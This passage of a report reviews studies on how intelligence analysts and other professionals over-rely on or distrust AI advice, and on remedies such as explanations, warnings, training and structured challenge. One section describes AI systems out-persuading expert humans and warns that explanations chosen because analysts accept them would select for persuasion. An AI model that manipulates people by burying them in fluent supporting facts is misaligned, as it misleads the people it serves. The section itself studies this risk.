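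Testing each type of link costs money, and the rates go out of date when the software or the data changes. An official scheme could require agencies to do this testing. According to Tsolova (2024) of the trade association techUK, CETaS recommended formally accrediting AI systems used in intelligence analysis. Each system would need a record of its inherent bias and what had been done about it. The scheme would also accredit each organisation's process for testing a system on a particular problem. This second part matters more to an analyst, because a ranker that works well on emails may work poorly on transcripts.

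### When explanations help and when they mislead

An explanation is useful if it makes a wrong answer easier to spot. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 731 people who used an AI to solve mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, because checking the AI then took less effort than solving the maze. They made little difference when the task was easy, or when the explanation was as hard to follow as the maze was to solve.

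Many explanations of software's output do not reduce both undue reliance and undue distrust. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of a mammogram that most influenced the software. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the software was right. When it was wrong, radiologists tended to overdiagnose, probably because they concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Similarly, an analyst whose software highlights "furnace" and "invoice" in an email could skip the paragraph about surgical implants.

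Explanations can do harm by being too long and detailed or too short and simple. Cecil and colleagues (2024) tested 1,403 people on choosing job applicants and found that complex explanations increased mental effort without reducing the damage from wrong advice. In a study of 220 clinicians prescribing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the software was wrong. Offering several kinds of explanation to 41 people who checked chemotherapy prescriptions didn't significantly improve their ability to detect errors.

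Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make people more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate, and that getting people to check for themselves is more promising. The studies they reviewed support the first conclusion fairly well, though the review excluded conference papers, where a lot of research on AI explanations appears. The second conclusion relies heavily on a few experiments, and one of them, by Kupfer and colleagues, supports it less strongly than Romeo and Conti suggest.

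The only experiment here on working analysts had more favourable results. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, recruited ten intelligence analysts from the UK's police, National Crime Agency, armed forces and prison service. Each had at least three years' experience of analysing networks. They questioned a search system called Pan to find out who owned a phone that had sent "I'll buy the gun" to a known criminal. All ten could see the people and links behind each answer, and five could also read what each search was trying to do and where it stopped.

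If an analyst asked how two people were connected, Pan looked for a chain of no more than three links. One analyst assumed that no result meant no connection, then read the description and said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right." Another analyst, who didn't have the descriptions, assumed that Pan had retrieved every indirect link and so discounted a key suspect.

The five people who had the descriptions understood the system significantly better than the other five and had fewer pauses of over three minutes. They also settled on a hypothesis faster, which fits Dstl's warning that analysts trust an opaque system less and that this lack of trust slows work down. But they didn't understand the case itself significantly better, and everyone reached a plausible answer. Hepenstal and colleagues measured understanding by counting remarks, and people who have just read about a search limit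 are more likely to mention it. The team had also designed Pan. Testing ten people on one case can't show much about accuracy.

Still, the type of explanation matters. Pan's descriptions showed what the search had left out, rather than giving reasons to believe an answer was right. An analyst can't see such omissions in a ranked list. A ranker could similarly report that it had not searched the dialect transcripts, or that it had compared only records with the same birth year.

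### What an explanation should contain

CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* treats explanation as a way for two parties to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. It distinguishes three levels, which the shipping agent's email can illustrate. A "cluster" is a set of features that tend to occur together, such as the furnace's trade name, the port and an invoice. A "belief" is a reason they occur together, perhaps that the missile programme buys through small freight firms. A "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to action, such as asking customs to hold the cargo.

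A ranker trained on analysts' marks has learned only that certain features occur together. If it finds three of these features and an analyst assumes, without noticing, that they indicate a procurement network, the software will seem to have found evidence of one. CREST's *AI and senior managers* warns that when a system gives no explanation, people fill the gap with their own beliefs and hunches. A partial explanation doesn't necessarily solve this. According to CREST's *AI and system developers*, people are very good at inventing a story for any set of highlighted features, particularly a story that fits what they already suspected.

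The developers' guide suggests letting analysts ask "what if" questions. An analyst could remove the port from the email and see whether the score falls from 0.83 to 0.69. If it does, and the port handles half the region's freight, the analyst has a reason to doubt the score. If the score barely changes, the port is no reason to doubt it. The technique could in principle reduce both undue reliance and undue distrust, but CREST offers it only as guidance and reports no trial of it.

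Another option is to withhold the software's answer and show comparable cases. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) tried this with 16 orthopaedic specialists looking for fractured vertebrae in X-rays. The system showed them similar past cases, including some that contradicted their first impression, and left the diagnosis to them. An analyst checking a possible match for Petr Novak could see two earlier pairs of similar records that each belonged to one man, and two that turned out to belong to cousins. An agency, unlike a hospital, may not have the stock of solved cases this requires.

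### When the software writes its own reasons

A language model can write a fluent explanation of why the email was ranked third, but that explanation may convince the analyst even if the ranking is wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more than expert humans did, including world championship debaters who had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

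The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. Once the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, experts who had been coached could match it. For an agency, this suggests that a long list of supporting facts is the riskiest kind of reason to put beside a score. Analysts won't have time to check twenty facts about one email, and the length of the list can impress them even if the three facts that matter are wrong.

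The comparison is limited because Hackenburg and colleagues' systems were used to try to change people's minds in conversation, while a ranker's explanation is a short text that an analyst reads alongside the evidence. Analysts are also trained to weigh sources. But a developer who kept whichever style of explanation led analysts to accept the most links would be selecting for persuasion, perhaps without meaning to. Developers should judge explanations by how well analysts using them tell right links from wrong ones, which they can measure with seeded items.

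The agency could easily limit the reason to two sentences, link each sentence to the passage it relies on, and require the best reason against the ranking as well. A short reason may still be too persuasive, since people writing at human speed can be persuasive too. The written reason also may not be what produced the score. If a separate model wrote it after the ranking, it may be a better-written version of the plausible stories CREST warns about.

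### Warnings and personal responsibility

The easiest remedy is to tell analysts that the software makes mistakes, or that they will be held responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues tested both on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors in each list: the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. This is similar to a test with seeded items, but with far more errors than a good ranker would make.

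| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more, but their choices were not significantly better. In the second task, the clearest increase was in reading transcripts of applicants' chats with a chatbot, where none of the planted errors could be found. A general warning prompts people to check but doesn't tell them where to look. The warning in this study also left people significantly more satisfied with their decisions, which is worrying because there was no clear gain in accuracy.

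The experiment may have missed a real benefit, because the group with basic instructions already got more than four out of five right and had little room to improve. Across the whole sample, people who checked more tended to choose better. This could be because checking works, or because careful people both check more and choose well. Kupfer and colleagues recommend warnings as a way to improve users' decisions, but their measure of correct choices doesn't support that.

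Telling people they were responsible and would have to justify their decision had no significant effect on checking or on choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons. People in experiments usually expect to be evaluated anyway, and earlier research found that accountability improves performance when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the outcome. An agency could therefore hold analysts accountable for opening both records before accepting a link, rather than for whether the link turns out to be false. This would suit intelligence work, where the outcome may not be known for years.

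The dashboard's design made little difference to accuracy. Participants who saw separate ratings for each applicant's education, abilities and personality spent longer on the overview page than those who saw one overall score, but did no better.

### Training and structured challenge

Knowing the subject protects people better than a warning does, though not completely. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. When the software suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the inexperienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Kücking and colleagues (2024) studied 210 nurses and doctors and found that those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice about wounds. Even short lessons may help. In another study, 40 students assessing loans relied less on an AI's wrong predictions when researchers gave them relevant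 knowledge about lending.

Experience may help intelligence analysts less. Dhami and Careless (2021) cite earlier research in which analysts' training and experience were unrelated to their performance. This may be because analysts seldom learn whether they were right. If so, an agency should train them on old cases with known answers.

The order of training examples affects how much people rely on an AI. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw an AI's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A trainer who begins with the software's worst mistake may lead analysts to ignore the software. Mixing right and wrong examples in roughly their true proportions seems safest, and trainers can use seeded items afterwards to check whether it worked.

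Structured challenge means making analysts argue against a conclusion before they accept it, for example by naming an innocent explanation for the vacuum furnace or a fact that would show Novak wasn't the passenger. Dhami and Careless developed a guide with prompts of this general kind for each stage of an analyst's work. Fourteen analysts reviewed the guide, which is a fair test of whether the prompts make sense to analysts, but not of whether they prevent mistakes.

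Prompts can easily push people towards one answer. In a study by Beck and colleagues, online workers accepted more of an AI's figures, both right and wrong, when rejecting one took extra typing. Challenging analysts only when they accept a link would probably have the opposite effect and make them reject more good links. A fair prompt asks for a reason whether they accept or reject the link. Because this takes time, an agency might use it only for the links that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

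### Remedies that trade one error for the other

Some remedies make analysts more cautious about all advice, while others help them tell good advice from bad. The 60 disagreements show why this difference matters.

| Analyst | Good advice refused, out of 40 | Bad advice taken, out of 20 | Right answers, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 18 | 5 | 37 |
| More cautious | 24 | 2 | 34 |
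| More trusting | 12 | 9 | 39 |
| Better at telling them apart | 12 | 3 | 45 |

If a manager counts only how often analysts accept bad advice, an analyst who becomes too cautious will seem to have improved, even while getting fewer answers right. Training that starts with the software's failures is likely to make analysts too cautious in this way, as are repeated warnings and prompts that appear only when analysts accept a link. Making a judgment before seeing the software's answer can have the same effect on people who then won't change their minds, although the ingredient experiment found no such effect.

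Reassuring test results, early successes and fluent written reasons can stop an analyst from ignoring good links, but they can also lead the same analyst to accept more false ones. Error rates for each type of link, explanations that analysts can check quickly, and knowledge of the subject are the remedies most likely to reduce both errors. They are also the most expensive, because somebody has to test the software in detail or train the staff.

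Reducing undue reliance can be worthwhile even if it increases undue distrust. The cautious analyst rejects six more pieces of good advice and follows three fewer pieces of bad advice, so the change reduces total harm if a false link does more than twice as much harm as a missed one. Many agencies would accept that trade if a false link would put an innocent man under surveillance.

Being cautious about the items a system shows does not help analysts notice what it leaves out. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study accepted fewer wrongly raised risk categories than the inexperienced ones, but made about as many errors of omission. In five experiments on finding objects in images, Matzen and colleagues (2024) also found that people had more trouble noticing what the software had missed than rejecting its false alarms. Those people could at least see the whole image,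 whereas analysts don't read the messages below the threshold, so only an audit of the unread items would help.
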